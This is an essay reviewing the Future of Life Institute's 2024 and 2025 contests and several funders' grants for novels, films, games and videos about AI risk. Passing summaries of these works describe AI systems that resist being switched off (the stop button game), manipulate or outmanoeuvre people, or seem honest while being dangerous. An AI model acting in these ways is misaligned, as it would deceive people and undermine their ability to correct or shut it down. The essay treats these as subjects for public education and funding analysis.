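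The graphic novel *ZARA MARS* takes place in 2052, on a nine-month journey home from Mars. Captain Zara uses a link in her mind to talk to Sarvajña, the ship's sentient superintelligence, about the risks and rewards of such systems. They discuss rogue AI, people who use AI to do harm, and whether an AI system could be kind. Marcus Eriksen wrote the book, Alberto Hidalgo drew it and Vanessa Morrow designed its website. The book comes with a discussion guide for high school and college students.

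Eriksen has a superintelligence explain the danger of superintelligence, so a class could discuss whether the crew should trust it. If Max is right, a dangerous system would also seem helpful and honest, so Sarvajña's politeness is no evidence that the crew can trust it. Sarvajña is also conscious, though FLI's definition doesn't require consciousness. A reader new to the subject could easily conclude that an AI system has to be conscious to be dangerous.

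### The seven honourable mentions

The four videos are all explainers. Ramiro Castro's animated beginner's guide uses a playful story about the footballer Messi to show how an AI system could wipe out humanity without meaning any harm. *The Benefits and Dangers of Artificial Superintelligence*, a nine-minute illustrated video by Gavin Raffloer and Aaron Reslink, describes how a superintelligence could replace, outmanoeuvre and manipulate people. It ends with links to groups that work on alignment. Troy Bradley's 34-minute *What Comes After the Human Era?* looks at humanity's distant past and future and describes one of many possible outcomes.

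The longest video is *Lethal Intelligence Guide (Part 1)*, an 80-minute animated film. Its anonymous maker wanted to explain the whole case for existential risk in a way anyone could picture, and to make the subject normal dinner-table conversation.

In the management game *Ctrl+Cmd*, by a team of seven in the Philippines, the player runs a technology company and chooses which AI research to pursue. Each choice affects the company's AI and the rest of society, and the player sees the results at the end of their term. Justin Liang, the judge who worked for Google, enjoyed the game but couldn't tell why nearly every technical advance seemed to lower its "benefit to humanity" score. Unexplained scores are a particular risk for a game with a message. A character in a film can explain why a project is harmful, but a player who sees only a falling number has to guess the reason or trust the designers.

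Jurgen Gravestein's *This Is Not A Game* is a funny, retro-style quiz about the myths, hopes and risks surrounding superintelligence. Players who answer wrongly can continue from the same place. One judge wanted more explanation after correct answers too, since players can guess correctly without learning anything.

The only winning short story, *Beyond Control*, is for readers aged 16 to 25. Michael Backlund and Alexandra Sfez wrote it in English and French and added footnotes to support its claims. In the story, four scientists accidentally create an AI system that improves rapidly towards superintelligence. They feel wonder and terror as they run out of time to decide what to do, but the ending leaves some hope.

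### Fiction, explanation and the effect of the contest

Six of the 13 works are fiction and seven are explainers, if fiction includes any work built around invented events. The six are *Writing Doom*, the magazine covers, *The Great Plan*, *ZARA MARS*, *Beyond Control* and *Ctrl+Cmd*. The covers and the game are borderline because neither follows characters through a plot.

Four of the six prizewinners are fiction, compared with two of the seven honourable mentions, and fiction won $50,000 of the $70,000 in prize money. FLI never published how many of the 180 entries were fiction, so these figures don't show whether stories had a better chance. The fiction and nonfiction also overlap. In much of *Writing Doom* and *ZARA MARS*, characters explain superintelligence to each other, while Castro and Bradley use invented scenarios in their explainers. *The Great Plan* explains the least, since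 its readers never find out what the machine is doing.

The contest's effect depends partly on whether these works would have been made without it, and the evidence that it made a difference is strongest for *Writing Doom*. Shepherd had wondered since about 2017 whether she should make films about AI, but had not made one. On the podcast, she recalled seeing people put a lot of work into short films that got a dozen views on YouTube, and said she needed "some kind of demand" before she could take on something so difficult, which the contest provided. She said this to the organisation that had just given her $20,000, but her account is specific, and she had risked her own money before she knew she would win.

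Dr Waku told FLI that Bengio would "likely not have participated in this video without the competition". This is Dr Waku's guess about Bengio's reasons, and he does not say whether he would have made a video without Bengio. Bengio also had other ways to reach the public. FLI says he spoke by video link at one of its own events that autumn. The contest probably brought his views to Dr Waku's audience but did not draw him into the debate.

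*Lethal Intelligence Guide* was already under way when the contest opened, and its maker finished it in order to enter. The contest therefore had a smaller effect, at most leading to an earlier or more complete film. The summaries of the other ten works do not mention whether the contest had any effect.

Shepherd has since made another short film about AI, *Seat at the Table*, which she describes in an Effective Altruism Forum post of the same name. In the film, a girl called Eva visits her father's AI company and meets its main AI system, Liam, which she imagines as a polite and very clever child. Another founder of the company thinks the latest version is too dangerous to release, and Eva starts to doubt that her father can control it. Shepherd's early drafts focused on the risks, and she got stuck until she added the sense of wonder that had first drawn her to the subject.

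She now thinks that stories about AI, including her own, tend to be so gloomy that they discourage people from acting. She wrote that the usual remedy, showing how good the future could be, does almost nothing for her. In her next project she wants to make preventing a disaster look exciting, much as the writers plan to do at the end of *Writing Doom*.

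## The 2025 contest built around one essay

FLI launched the Keep the Future Human contest on 3 September 2025, with a deadline of 30 November. Entrants had to engage with Anthony Aguirre's essay of the same name, whereas entrants in 2024 could explain superintelligence in any way they liked.

### Aguirre's case for closing the gates

Aguirre, a cosmologist who co-founded FLI, first posted *Keep the Future Human* in November 2023 and revised it in March 2025. In the *Executive summary*, he describes AGI as combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks people could not control such a system because they could neither understand nor predict it, so it would take power from its makers instead of giving them more. He adds that even an AGI that did what its makers wanted could put most people out of work, concentrate power in a few companies or lead to war. Aguirre wants governments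 to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence while companies build what he calls Tool AI, which can be very powerful but lacks at least one of the three properties. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is blunter in his endorsement on the essay's *We must not build AI to replace humans* page. He says that creating AGI is suicidal and that people are doing it for benefits they can get without it.

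Aguirre sets out four measures in Keep The Future Human's *How to not build AGI*:

1. Developers would report how much computing power they use to train and run their largest models.
2. Governments would cap that computing power, at first at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total for any model's output and 10²⁰ operations per second. Both caps are a hundred times the level at which reporting would begin. Chips could help to enforce them, for example by shutting down if a licence is not renewed.
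3. Developers of systems with all three dangerous properties would be liable for any harm, even if nobody could prove they had been careless. They could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could keep it safe and under control.
4. Regulators would license AI systems according to risk, and the most capable would need safety guarantees before anyone developed them.

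The plan relies mainly on the caps on computing power to prevent superintelligence, and Aguirre acknowledges their weaknesses. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a system can do. As chips get faster, smaller and smaller groups of them would reach the caps, and better algorithms might require a lower cap or make computing power largely irrelevant. The plan also depends on the United States and China each deciding not to build superintelligence.

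Aguirre calls political and social will "the key missing ingredient". He writes in a footnote that people will probably see the danger only through intense work by education and advocacy groups or through a serious disaster caused by AI. He hopes for the former, and the contest was part of that work.

### What FLI asked for, and who judged it

FLI advised entrants to set aside two or three hours to read Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* (2025). The essay already had a ten-minute summary and a five-minute illustrated web version, so FLI had less need of another short text than of work in other forms. The contest page suggests a dozen, including a video essay, a comic, a game that simulates a society facing superintelligence, and the diagrams that the essay "should have had but didn't". Other suggestions were a 3,000-word story about a person in 2050 who looks back on how humanity came to flourish,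 and a platform for a new political party, which is close to the political advocacy that Vitalik Buterin later complained about.

Judges looked first at whether an entrant understood the essay and whether the work would spread the essay's ideas and motivate people to act on them. They also scored accessibility and, unlike in 2024, gave craft its own criterion. FLI dropped the 2024 criterion for scientific accuracy, so an entrant could repeat a mistake from the essay without losing marks.

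Aguirre presents some disputed claims as settled. For example, he writes that the vast majority of experts no longer find it tenable that AGI is decades away. His evidence for short timelines includes forecasts from Metaculus, a prediction website he helped create, which give a 25 per cent chance of AGI, "by some definition", within one or two years and a 50 per cent chance within two to five. Anyone can make forecasts on the site, so these figures can't show what most AI researchers believe.

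Aguirre judged the entries with colleagues from FLI, which announced no outside panel. In 2024, eight of the nine judges came from outside FLI. Aguirre could tell better than anyone whether an entrant had understood his essay, but he and his colleagues already agreed with it, which made it harder for them to judge how a sceptical stranger would react. The rules didn't require entrants to agree with Aguirre, but a work that argued against his measures had little chance of winning because it could hardly motivate people to support them.

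### The new rules and the problems behind them

FLI gave reasons for only some of its new rules, but most of them address a difficulty that had come up in 2024.

No entry could take more than 20 minutes to watch, play or read, which FLI took to mean about 3,500 words of text. This limit would have ruled out *Writing Doom*. Short works are easier to share and quicker to judge, and FLI planned to contact applicants in early December, days after the deadline.

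The distribution plan was meant to stop good work from going unseen. In 2024 FLI had relied heavily on its own website and newsletter to share the winning works, and many of the people it reached that way presumably knew about AI risk already. In 2025 it asked entrants to name a specific audience, the channel where they would publish and how people would hear about the work. The plan was optional, but the judges considered its strength when they scored accessibility, so entrants without one were at a disadvantage. Entrants without an existing following were also at a disadvantage, although FLI suggested finding other channels that might publish the work. The judges also had to score the plans before anyone had carried them out, and a confidently written plan might still bring in very few viewers.

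Entrants also explained how they would spend $500 on distribution, and FLI could give that much or more to prizewinners with especially strong plans. These grants met a clear need, since an artist who has spent all their money making a film may have none left to promote it. But $500 does not buy much advertising, and entrants who won no prize got nothing, however good their plans. Giving $500 to all 24 winners would have cost FLI $12,000.

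Winners had to publish during the 48 hours before FLI announced the results, and FLI disqualified anyone who published earlier. This meant the works would all be new and already online when people went looking for them after the announcement. The rule also cut the wait after the deadline from eight weeks to about two.

For the AI statement, entrants rated their use of AI from 0 ("not even spellcheck") to 10 (entirely generated by AI) and described it in one sentence. The idea may have come from Aguirre. In the acknowledgements to his essay on Keep The Future Human, he gave himself about 3 out of 10 on a "well-established standard", then admitted that no such standard existed but said there should be one. A numerical rating helps judges compare hundreds of entries quickly, but FLI defined only the two ends of the scale, so entrants could rate the same amount of AI use differently. FLI told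 entrants to be thoughtful about using AI but did not say whether a high number would count against them.

FLI also offered a $30 Amazon voucher for each new entrant a person referred. It wanted as many people as possible to take part and said that they didn't need to know anything about AI. The voucher more than made up for the disadvantage of telling a friend about the contest and so gaining a rival. If 300 people with equal chances compete for about $110,000, one more rival costs each of them little more than $1 in expected winnings. To discourage people from collecting vouchers for junk, FLI paid only for "sincere" submissions.

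### Results and prize money

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) received more than 300 submissions, according to *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), the newsletter that announced the results. That was up from about 180 in 2024, but it is hard to say how much the vouchers contributed, because FLI also offered more prizes and its newsletter had grown from 43,000 to more than 70,000 subscribers.

FLI awarded five grand prizes of $10,000, ten runner-up prizes of $5,000 and nine special prizes. It had advertised up to five special prizes of $2,500 each for the best entries in categories such as youth work, positive visions of the future and unusual formats, and it gave no reason for the increase. If all nine special prizes were $2,500, FLI paid out $122,500 in total, but it has reported only that the figure was over $100,000.

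On that assumption, the prizes came to about $410 per entry, and 8 per cent of entries won money. Both figures are slightly too high because FLI gave the number of submissions only as "300+". In 2024 the prizes came to about $390 per entry, but only about 3 per cent of entries won money. The smaller prizes in 2025 gave people who were unlikely to finish in the top five a better reason to enter.

### The five grand prize winners

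Three of the five grand prize winners are games, although no game had won money in 2024. The two digital games each had a single creator, and the board game had two. AI coding tools may have helped, but the newsletter doesn't include the winners' ratings for AI use.

*The AI After Tomorrow*, by Beatrice Malfa and Paolo Tognozzi, is a print-and-play board game for two people. The players work together to find four Solutions that will contain an AGI before six Consequences occur. The Solutions probably correspond to Aguirre's four measures. Because the players win or lose together, neither has a reason to race ahead of the other. The game therefore illustrates the cooperation Aguirre wants well, but not the rivalry that he thinks makes cooperation so difficult.

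In Radina Kraeva's *The Alignment Game*, the player is an "AI Policy Czar" in 2025 and 2026 who makes seven decisions on issues such as limits on computing power, liability and work with other countries. Each decision changes the risk from AGI, the public's trust and the level of international cooperation, and the story has six possible endings. Players can replay the game with one decision changed to see what difference it makes. But Kraeva had to decide in advance how well each policy would work, so a happy ending is no evidence that the player's policies would succeed in the real world.

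Nick Shapiro made *The Choice Before Us*, in which the player runs a small AI company. He describes it in *A browser game about AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. As the company grows, a rival appears. If the player builds too slowly, the rival takes their resources, and if they build too fast without enough work on alignment, everyone loses. Later the player can support or oppose a set of safety rules. If the rules pass, the rival will probably cheat and be shut down, but by then the world depends on the player's inventions, so the pressure to keep building remains. The player wins by building Tool AI.

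Shapiro also made the game's buttons and menus misbehave as the player's AI becomes more powerful, because he wanted misalignment to feel "real and a little unsettling". One player enjoyed realising that they had been unlocking autonomy, generality and intelligence one at a time as rewards, and had assembled an AGI without noticing. This is a clever way to teach Aguirre's definition of AGI. Like Max in *Writing Doom*, Shapiro distrusts stories in which the heroes win because they are the heroes. He tried to make the game as unforgiving as reality, though he says it is not a simulation and that he made compromises to make it fun. One of the game's most hopeful assumptions is that somebody catches the cheating rival, and Aguirre's plan depends on governments being able to do the same.

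*Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, a 3D animation by Vin Sixsmith and Renzo Stadhouder, is the most direct response to the brief. It explains the race to build AGI, goes through the four measures and tells viewers how they can help.

*The Button* by Vaibhav Jain is the only short story among the five. Its narrator researches alignment at a fictional leading AI company and is terrified that the company will win the race to AGI. FLI praised Jain for showing the point of view of people inside the companies, which it thinks others overlook. The story also dramatizes one of Aguirre's main arguments, that competition can keep people in a race they would prefer to stop because no company can easily stop alone.

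### Other entries, and who was drawn in

Some entrants published their work or wrote about it elsewhere, whether or not it won a prize. *When the Machines Remembered Us* (Adekoya, 2025) took up FLI's suggestion of a story set in 2050. In it, Oluwatosin Olusegun, an economist and teacher in Lagos, remembers how the world moved from near-chaos to cooperation once AI systems began to show compassion as well as intelligence. The moral is that values, not algorithms, saved the future. The story is an odd fit with the essay, since Aguirre wants AI to remain a tool and a compassionate machine sounds more like a person.

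Others wrote songs, which weren't among FLI's suggestions. *A song for a better future with AI* came from a songwriter who had argued in 2023 that people could have an amazing future without AGI by using specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The songwriter was delighted to find similar arguments in Aguirre's essay and applied as soon as the contest came up.

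FLI had hoped to attract people who were new to the subject, but this songwriter already agreed with Aguirre, and Shapiro was a long-time reader of LessWrong. Two people can't represent 300 entries, and people who post on such forums are more likely than most to already know the arguments. The contest still seems to have made a difference to Shapiro, who had wanted to make a game of this type for some time but had never got around to it. He said the contest "seemed like a good time". He hopes that players will share the game with friends and relatives who have heard of alignment but don't see why it matters.

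Another song, "PaperClip Apocalypse", was written and recorded for the contest in November 2025. Its makers later sought money for a short documentary and a music video, which a $500 mini-grant could not cover. They posted their request, *PaperClip Apocalypse*, on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. Their model was "We Are the World", the 1985 charity single, and they hoped that some famous performers would join them.

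## Grants for novels, films and online creators

"PaperClip Apocalypse", a planned documentary, could not have entered a contest because its makers could not yet afford to film it. A grant can pay for work at that stage, but the funder has to choose between proposals without seeing the finished result. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made hundreds of these choices, mostly about research, and its managers sometimes explained them at length.

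### How the LTFF chose

An applicant described a project, its budget and their own background. The fund then gave the application to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. The investigator could interview the applicant, read their earlier work and contact people who knew them. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold. In 2023 the threshold was 2.9, up from between 2.0 and 2.5 in earlier years, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*

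Suppose the investigator loves a proposed novel and gives it 4, but two colleagues give it 2 and 2.5. The average is 2.83, so the novelist gets the money at a threshold of 2.5 but not at 2.9. A higher threshold hurts projects that divide the managers most, and fiction probably divides them more than technical research does. The fund relied less on arithmetic in its early years. In spring 2019 the managers combined independent votes with discussion, according to a post on the EA Forum.

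The threshold also depended on how much money the fund had, so the same proposal for a novel could succeed one year and fail the next. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023* that they raised the threshold at the end of 2022 because less funding was available. They estimate that 28 per cent of the grants they had made earlier that year would have failed under the new threshold. By the summer of 2023 they had also put on hold about 40 per cent of the projects that passed it.

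Applicants still had much better odds than contest entrants. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the LTFF accepted 37 per cent of all applications and half of those that passed its initial screening. The median wait for an answer was 29 days. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, counts 878 applications and 263 grants worth about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023. That averages roughly $10,400 per application, compared with about $390 per entry in the Future of Life Institute's 2024 contest. Most of the money went to researchers, so artists could not count on the same odds, but those who were rejected lost only the time they spent writing a proposal.

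The managers often started from 70 per cent of what a person could earn in industry when setting a stipend for someone without a track record. A programmer who could earn $100,000 a year would get about $17,500 for three months. Caleb Parikh, who directed EA Funds, defended the rule by pointing to researchers who could earn more than $400,000 at an AI company. The rule is much harder to apply to a novelist, who usually has no employer and may earn almost nothing from one book and a good living from the next.

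A novelist also had to compete with scientists for the same money. The Long-Term Future Fund later published nine fictionalised examples of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, ranging from $6,000 to $175,000. They include weekend work on making language models easier to interpret, safety standards for companies that make DNA, and three years of doctoral research on predicting how AI systems behave. None is for a novel, film or game, and the closest is $25,000 for a legal expert to finish a book about AI governance.

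### A three-month trial for a novelist

In the two years before she applied to the LTFF in 2019, Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg wrote 1.2 million words of fan fiction based on *The Last Herald-Mage*, a fantasy trilogy by Mercedes Lackey, mostly while working full-time. She read about AI safety and decision theory for it, and about ten effective altruists commented on her drafts. She expected an original novel about existential risk to take about a year. The $20,000 grant paid for the first three months, in which she hoped to write a detailed outline and several chapters and find out whether writing full-time suited her.

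A year's work at the same rate would have cost $80,000, so the fund could stop after spending a quarter of that if the trial went badly. Oliver Habryka liked this arrangement because it left the grantee free to do something else.

Habryka had made a general case for fiction, but he also had to decide whether she could write the book and whether the money would make a difference. He wrote in his EA Funds report that people whose taste he trusted had read her fan fiction and felt they had learned from it, for example about moral philosophy and handling a crisis. He had also seen her organise events and run other difficult projects, which made him more confident that she would stay motivated and promote the book outside the effective altruism movement.

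The evidence was reasonable, but it came from people in the same small community. A novelist Habryka had never met, whose work no one he trusted had read, would have struggled to provide similar evidence.

Habryka worried mainly that Dixon-Luinenburg might lose interest once she had to write for a purpose instead of for pleasure, or that she might write an engaging novel that didn't help anyone understand the issues. A three-month trial is a good test of motivation, but strangers would have to read the novel before anyone could tell whether it helped them understand the issues.

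He also considered why the fund should pay someone who had written more than a million words for free. He thought it was wrong to refuse to pay people just because they would do valuable work anyway, and hoped that a paid example would encourage other writers. He expected full-time work to improve the parts of writing she found less stimulating, such as editing and restructuring. Her application partly supports this, since she said her fan fiction needed a shorter version with a stronger beginning and better pacing.

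It helped Dixon-Luinenburg that she was the only applicant in that round who proposed to explain such ideas through fiction. Habryka often backed a project because he wanted more work of its type and had few others to choose from. Even so, the LTFF spent little on fiction. Her grant and those to Timothy Underwood and Suzy Shepherd, described below, total $60,000, less than 0.2 per cent of the nearly $35 million the fund gave away.

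Habryka's assessment was a forecast, written before her three-month trial began. He does not appear to have published a later account of how it went.

### Timothy Underwood's fantasy novel

The LTFF gave Underwood $15,000 in February 2022 to write a science fiction or fantasy novel based on the effective altruism community. His novel is easier to follow from grant to publication, but the fund's reasons for supporting it are much harder to find. Bergal and colleagues list the grant in one line of a table in their report, and discuss only about 15 of their 327 grants in detail.

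He had first applied to ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander wrote that Habryka, Bergal and the rest of the LTFF team had taken over evaluating the programme's AI applications, which is probably how the novel reached the fund. Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, provided about 45 per cent of the LTFF's money that year, so it indirectly paid for nearly half the grant.

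In *I'm writing a novel to promote EA*, Underwood explains that he had made a living for years by self-publishing novels, mainly *Pride and Prejudice* fan fiction. He wanted to take three to five months off from other projects to write this one. His grant comes to $3,000 to $5,000 a month over that period, while Dixon-Luinenburg received almost $6,700 a month. Underwood was also a safer choice in one respect, because he had repeatedly finished books and sold them to the public.

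Underwood had thought about how fiction affects opinion before he asked for money. His essay *When can Fiction Change the World?* describes four ways a story can have a large effect. One is to make people who already agree with a cause care about it much more, as he thinks *Uncle Tom's Cabin* did for opponents of slavery.

The hero of Underwood's novel, Isaac, is an effective altruist who is killed by a van and wakes up in the body of a powerful magical warrior. War is coming to the island where he wakes, and he wants to help as many people as he can without dying again. Underwood planned to include AI among other subjects, and he asked forum members which ideas about AI safety were worth spreading and which might be dangerous.

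He also wanted likeable characters to argue against effective altruism. One character might feel a special duty to their own community, while another might care more about being kind than about making the biggest difference. This would have been a risky choice in one of FLI's contests, but the LTFF didn't require recipients to share its aims.

*I've written a Fantasy Novel to Promote Effective Altruism* announced a finished draft and asked for criticism of the novel's philosophical arguments. The plan was to release chapters free on Royal Road and SpaceBattles, two websites where fantasy readers follow serials, and then sell the complete book. *EA novel published on Amazon* later announced its publication. One commenter asked how the novel promoted effective altruism. Another had opened a printed copy with housemates, who hated the font so much that one of them swore never to read the book.

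A few forum replies can't show how ordinary fantasy readers felt about the book. Small audiences are a more general problem with funding novels. One commenter on *Why I think the EA Community should write more fiction* says that most published novels sell fewer than 10,000 copies, doubts that free online fiction does any better, and thinks most readers would not be influenced much unless the writer was exceptionally good. Underwood's chapters are free, but he still has to persuade people to start a long book.

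### A game, a podcast and a popular book

The LTFF paid more for some other attempts to reach the public than it paid for either novel.

| Recipient | Grant | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg | $20,000 (2019) | Three-month trial for a novel |
| Timothy Underwood | $15,000 (2022) | Fantasy novel |
| Conor Sullivan | $100,000 (2022) | Video game about the stop button problem |
| Darren McKee | $50,000 (2022) | Non-fiction book on the threat of AGI |
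| Daniel Filan | $23,544 (2023) | Twelve podcast episodes |
| Suzy Shepherd | $25,000 (2025) | Short film |

Sullivan's grant paid for developing and marketing a game about the stop button problem, an AI system's reason to resist being switched off. The game was intended for the public and for people in science and engineering. The grant was ten times the prize FLI gave each winning digital game in 2025, although the creators of those games had to find players themselves. The fund published no reasons for choosing Sullivan's project.

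Bergal explained why the fund supported Filan, whose podcast features interviews with AI safety researchers. She had listened to or read several episodes and thought he asked good questions, and informal talks had helped her understand research better than papers had. A series is easier to judge than a first novel because the next episodes will probably resemble the existing ones. The fund paid Filan just under $2,000 per episode.

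The LTFF also supported Michel Justen's animated video essay about how AI could speed up AI research, according to the entry *Create an animated video essay explaining how AI could accelerate AI R&D* on Longterm Wiki, a website that collects grant records.

### Suzy Shepherd after *Writing Doom*

Three months after *Writing Doom* won FLI's grand prize, the LTFF gave Shepherd $25,000 for a short film at a film school. She was studying for a master's degree in film editing around then. The film is almost certainly *Seat at the Table*, because Shepherd says in *Development time for next film project* that she raised money for it from the LTFF and FLI. She does not say how much FLI gave, so $25,000 is a minimum for their combined funding.

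Suzy Shepherd made the film for people who know little about AI, to explain quickly what the technology is and how far it has come. She asked forum members to show it to such people and tell her how they reacted. She had found similar reports about *Writing Doom* extremely helpful, though people may be more likely to tell a filmmaker about good reactions than bad ones.

There is no good evidence of an earlier LTFF grant that could change the true cost of *Writing Doom*. Shepherd said that she paid for the film herself, and she mentions the LTFF only as a funder of *Seat at the Table*. The number of grants listed beside a person's name on Longterm Wiki can't settle the question either, because the site may list a grant more than once. Longterm Wiki's *6-month salary to produce 2 AI governance white papers* appears to list the same $1,100 travel grant to a researcher called Morgan Simpson twice.

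Shepherd's next film has no funding yet, and she is asking donors on Manifund for about $10,000 to research and structure the story. She expects to find money for the full production elsewhere once she has something concrete to pitch. Without the grant, she would take on corporate work that she would have to finish even after other funding arrived, delaying the start of the film by two to three months. She acknowledges that she may not have a pitch ready in time, or may find that the idea doesn't work.

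Like Dixon-Luinenburg's trial, this is a small payment to test whether a larger project is worth pursuing. Manifund also publishes experimental ratings written by Claude, an AI model. Claude described Shepherd's plan as vague but a good bet on a proven communicator.

She could not have relied on that reputation two years earlier. A funder with only her proposal for *Writing Doom* might well have turned it down, since a conversation in one room does not sound exciting in a proposal. She took the risk herself, won a prize, and could then show funders what she could do. Her experience is a strong argument for offering both prizes and grants, but this route is open only to artists who can afford to make the first film.

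### FLI's project for professional storytellers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) describes a recommended grant of $250,000 for a project led by Romain Vakilitabar. The project aims to "democratize AI discourse" and get storytellers to cover AI safety in the mass media. Vakilitabar's collaborators are PopShift, which works with screenwriters, and Metagov and RadicalXChange, which work on new forms of democratic governance.

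The sum is ten times the LTFF's grant to Shepherd and more than FLI appears to have paid in prizes in both of its contests on superintelligence. FLI published the description on 12 May 2026 but may have awarded the money earlier.

Unlike a novelist who gets $15,000 to write a novel, the project can promise only to try to influence what other storytellers write. If it succeeds, one television series could reach far more people than all of the LTFF's fiction grants put together. But the writers and their producers would still decide what to make, and it would be difficult to tell whether they would have written about AI anyway, since mass media already had plenty of stories about AI before FLI made the grant.

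In its short description of the project, FLI does not mention any script, series or event that the project has produced. The $250,000 is therefore best understood as the cost of trying to reach professional writers, and nobody can yet calculate a cost per finished work.

### Paying people who make videos

Some funders now support creators instead of single works. A YouTuber with regular viewers can cover AI repeatedly, while a novelist or filmmaker may have to find a new audience each time. The terms can vary a lot, as three programmes show.

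The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* is for people who have an audience or a strong idea for reaching a new one. FLI especially wants creators who will cover AI safety regularly. Its six examples include explainer videos, a TikTok account with daily AI news, a newsletter about research papers, a podcast for general listeners, and a short series about AGI and jobs on an existing education channel. None of them is a drama or a work of fiction.

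FLI gives no minimum or maximum grant amount in its call for applications. Creators must disclose its support in whatever way suits their platform. Since September 2026, FLI has given priority to three topics: the race to replace people with AI and the alternatives to it, the harms and incidents that advanced systems cause, and how people might lose control of those systems. It also warns that reviews are taking longer than usual, which makes the grants harder to use for videos about current news.

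A creator's existing audience reduces one of the biggest risks in FLI's contests, that a good work will find no viewers. But the effect of the money is harder to judge, since a technology channel might have covered AI risk anyway. A creator who depends on FLI for several months of income may also hesitate to criticise its views. Even if the creator discloses the payment, viewers can't know what the creator would have said without it.

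Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, announced a paid three-month fellowship to train twenty newer creators. Fellows would work full-time and in person on videos, podcasts or short social media clips. Mox hoped to create "America's Next Top AI Safety Communicator". It did not name the fellows or state the size of their stipends in the announcement.

Mox justified the fellowship with an estimate that each dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about two hours of viewing. The estimate covers AI safety videos in general, and twenty newcomers might do much better or worse. Mox's examples for its fellows to follow include interviews with AI leaders, explainer channels and *AI 2027*, which is the closest of the three to a story and forecasts in detail how very capable AI could arrive.

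The third programme, a Berkeley residency called "Plz Don't Kill Us", offers free housing and food to up to 100 creators, who in return must each post a short video or other item about existential risk every day. Winsome Marketing's *Grimes, AI Doom, and a Berkeley Residency* (2026) describes these terms and draws partly on an interview with Aella, a data scientist and sex researcher who co-founded the residency. It is a marketing company's blog post, so its figures need more caution than a funder's own records would.

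According to the post, the organisers wanted to raise $800,000 and had secured about 60 per cent of it, or $480,000. The money came through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes donations mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The mentors include the MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes. If the organisers filled all 100 places and spent the whole $800,000, the programme would cost $8,000 per creator.

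A daily deadline suits platforms where creators need to post often to build an audience, but it leaves little time to check facts. A hundred people posting every day would publish about 3,000 items in a month. Aella said that she cares about accuracy and wouldn't accept just anybody. Careful selection helps, but even careful people make mistakes when they have to explain a difficult subject in a day. The residency also openly aims to get viewers to act, for example by calling their political representatives, so an exaggerated video could send people to a politician with a claim that is easy to dismiss.

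Winsome Marketing also mentions the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for creators that began in January.

Free housing and a full-time stipend help people who could not otherwise spend months on unpaid videos. They are less useful to people with children or a job in another city, who would be better off with a grant they could use at home. All three programmes also favour people who can publish frequently, while Shepherd needs months just to work out the structure of one film.

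### Where a novelist can apply now

The LTFF, one of the few funders that had paid for novels, closed in 2026, but some of its money and managers remain in the field. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, about $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and other projects, overseen by the old managers. About $900,000 more was to start the Transformative AI Fund.

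The old managers planned to distribute much of the $2.8 million through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that Habryka started. Its first round is expected to give away $15 million to $25 million from several funders. Individuals can apply, and rounds should follow about every three months. The LTFF also forwarded nearly all the applications that applicants had agreed to share.

At Lightcone Commons, evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides how much to rely on each evaluator. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, funders giving away $10 million and $5 million would pay $20,000 and $10,000 towards a $30,000 film they both want to support. A novel that one evaluator loves and the others dislike may do better here than under the LTFF's averaging, because one funder who trusts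 that evaluator can be enough. Habryka, who made the most detailed case for funding fiction in 2019, will take part in the first round.

Some of the managers also plan to continue part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund). According to its *Our grantmaking process*, the fund scores applications from −5 to +5, as the LTFF did, with a threshold likely to be between 2.5 and 3. A divisive proposal would face much the same difficulty there as at the LTFF.

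The Transformative AI Fund accepts applications at any time, including from individuals. Its managers expect most of their grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to succeed spectacularly, an approach that suits fiction. But they give priority to technical safety and governance, and they think the field mainly lacks organisations that can hire people and use large donations. A grant for a novel would not create such an organisation. A novelist's best argument is probably that the book would bring new people into the field, since the fund also supports work that does this.

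According to the LTFF's closing statement, unusual grants, such as those to individuals or for work close to advocacy, remain within the new fund's scope, and its parent charity is trying to make them easier to handle. The new managers have not yet shown that they will make such grants. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, writes in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it can't rely on its evaluation of the LTFF to judge a fund with a new team and a different scope. The Transformative AI Fund plans to publish its first quarterly report before the end of 2026, including the reasoning behind a representative selection of grants.

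## Which messages were rewarded

### What the funders asked for

The Future of Life Institute's 2022 Worldbuilding Contest ruled out cautionary entries. Its ground rules required a fictional 2045 in which "The world is not dystopian", so each team had to imagine how people had learned to live well with AGI.

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked entrants to its Superintelligence Imagined contest about the threat from superintelligence, but not about what anyone should do about it. Entrants could therefore propose any remedy, or none. FLI wrote in its results newsletter that it had launched the contest to help educate the public about the serious risks of AGI and superintelligence.

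The 2025 contest also promoted a particular remedy. Its page on Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep The Future Human stated that it was time to close the gates on AGI and superintelligence, and called the essay "a message that our world desperately needs to hear". The Future of Life Institute (2025) began its EA Forum advertisement more mildly, describing the contest as one for digital media that raises awareness of existential risks from AI. A person can be well aware of those risks and still reject Aguirre's plan for avoiding them.

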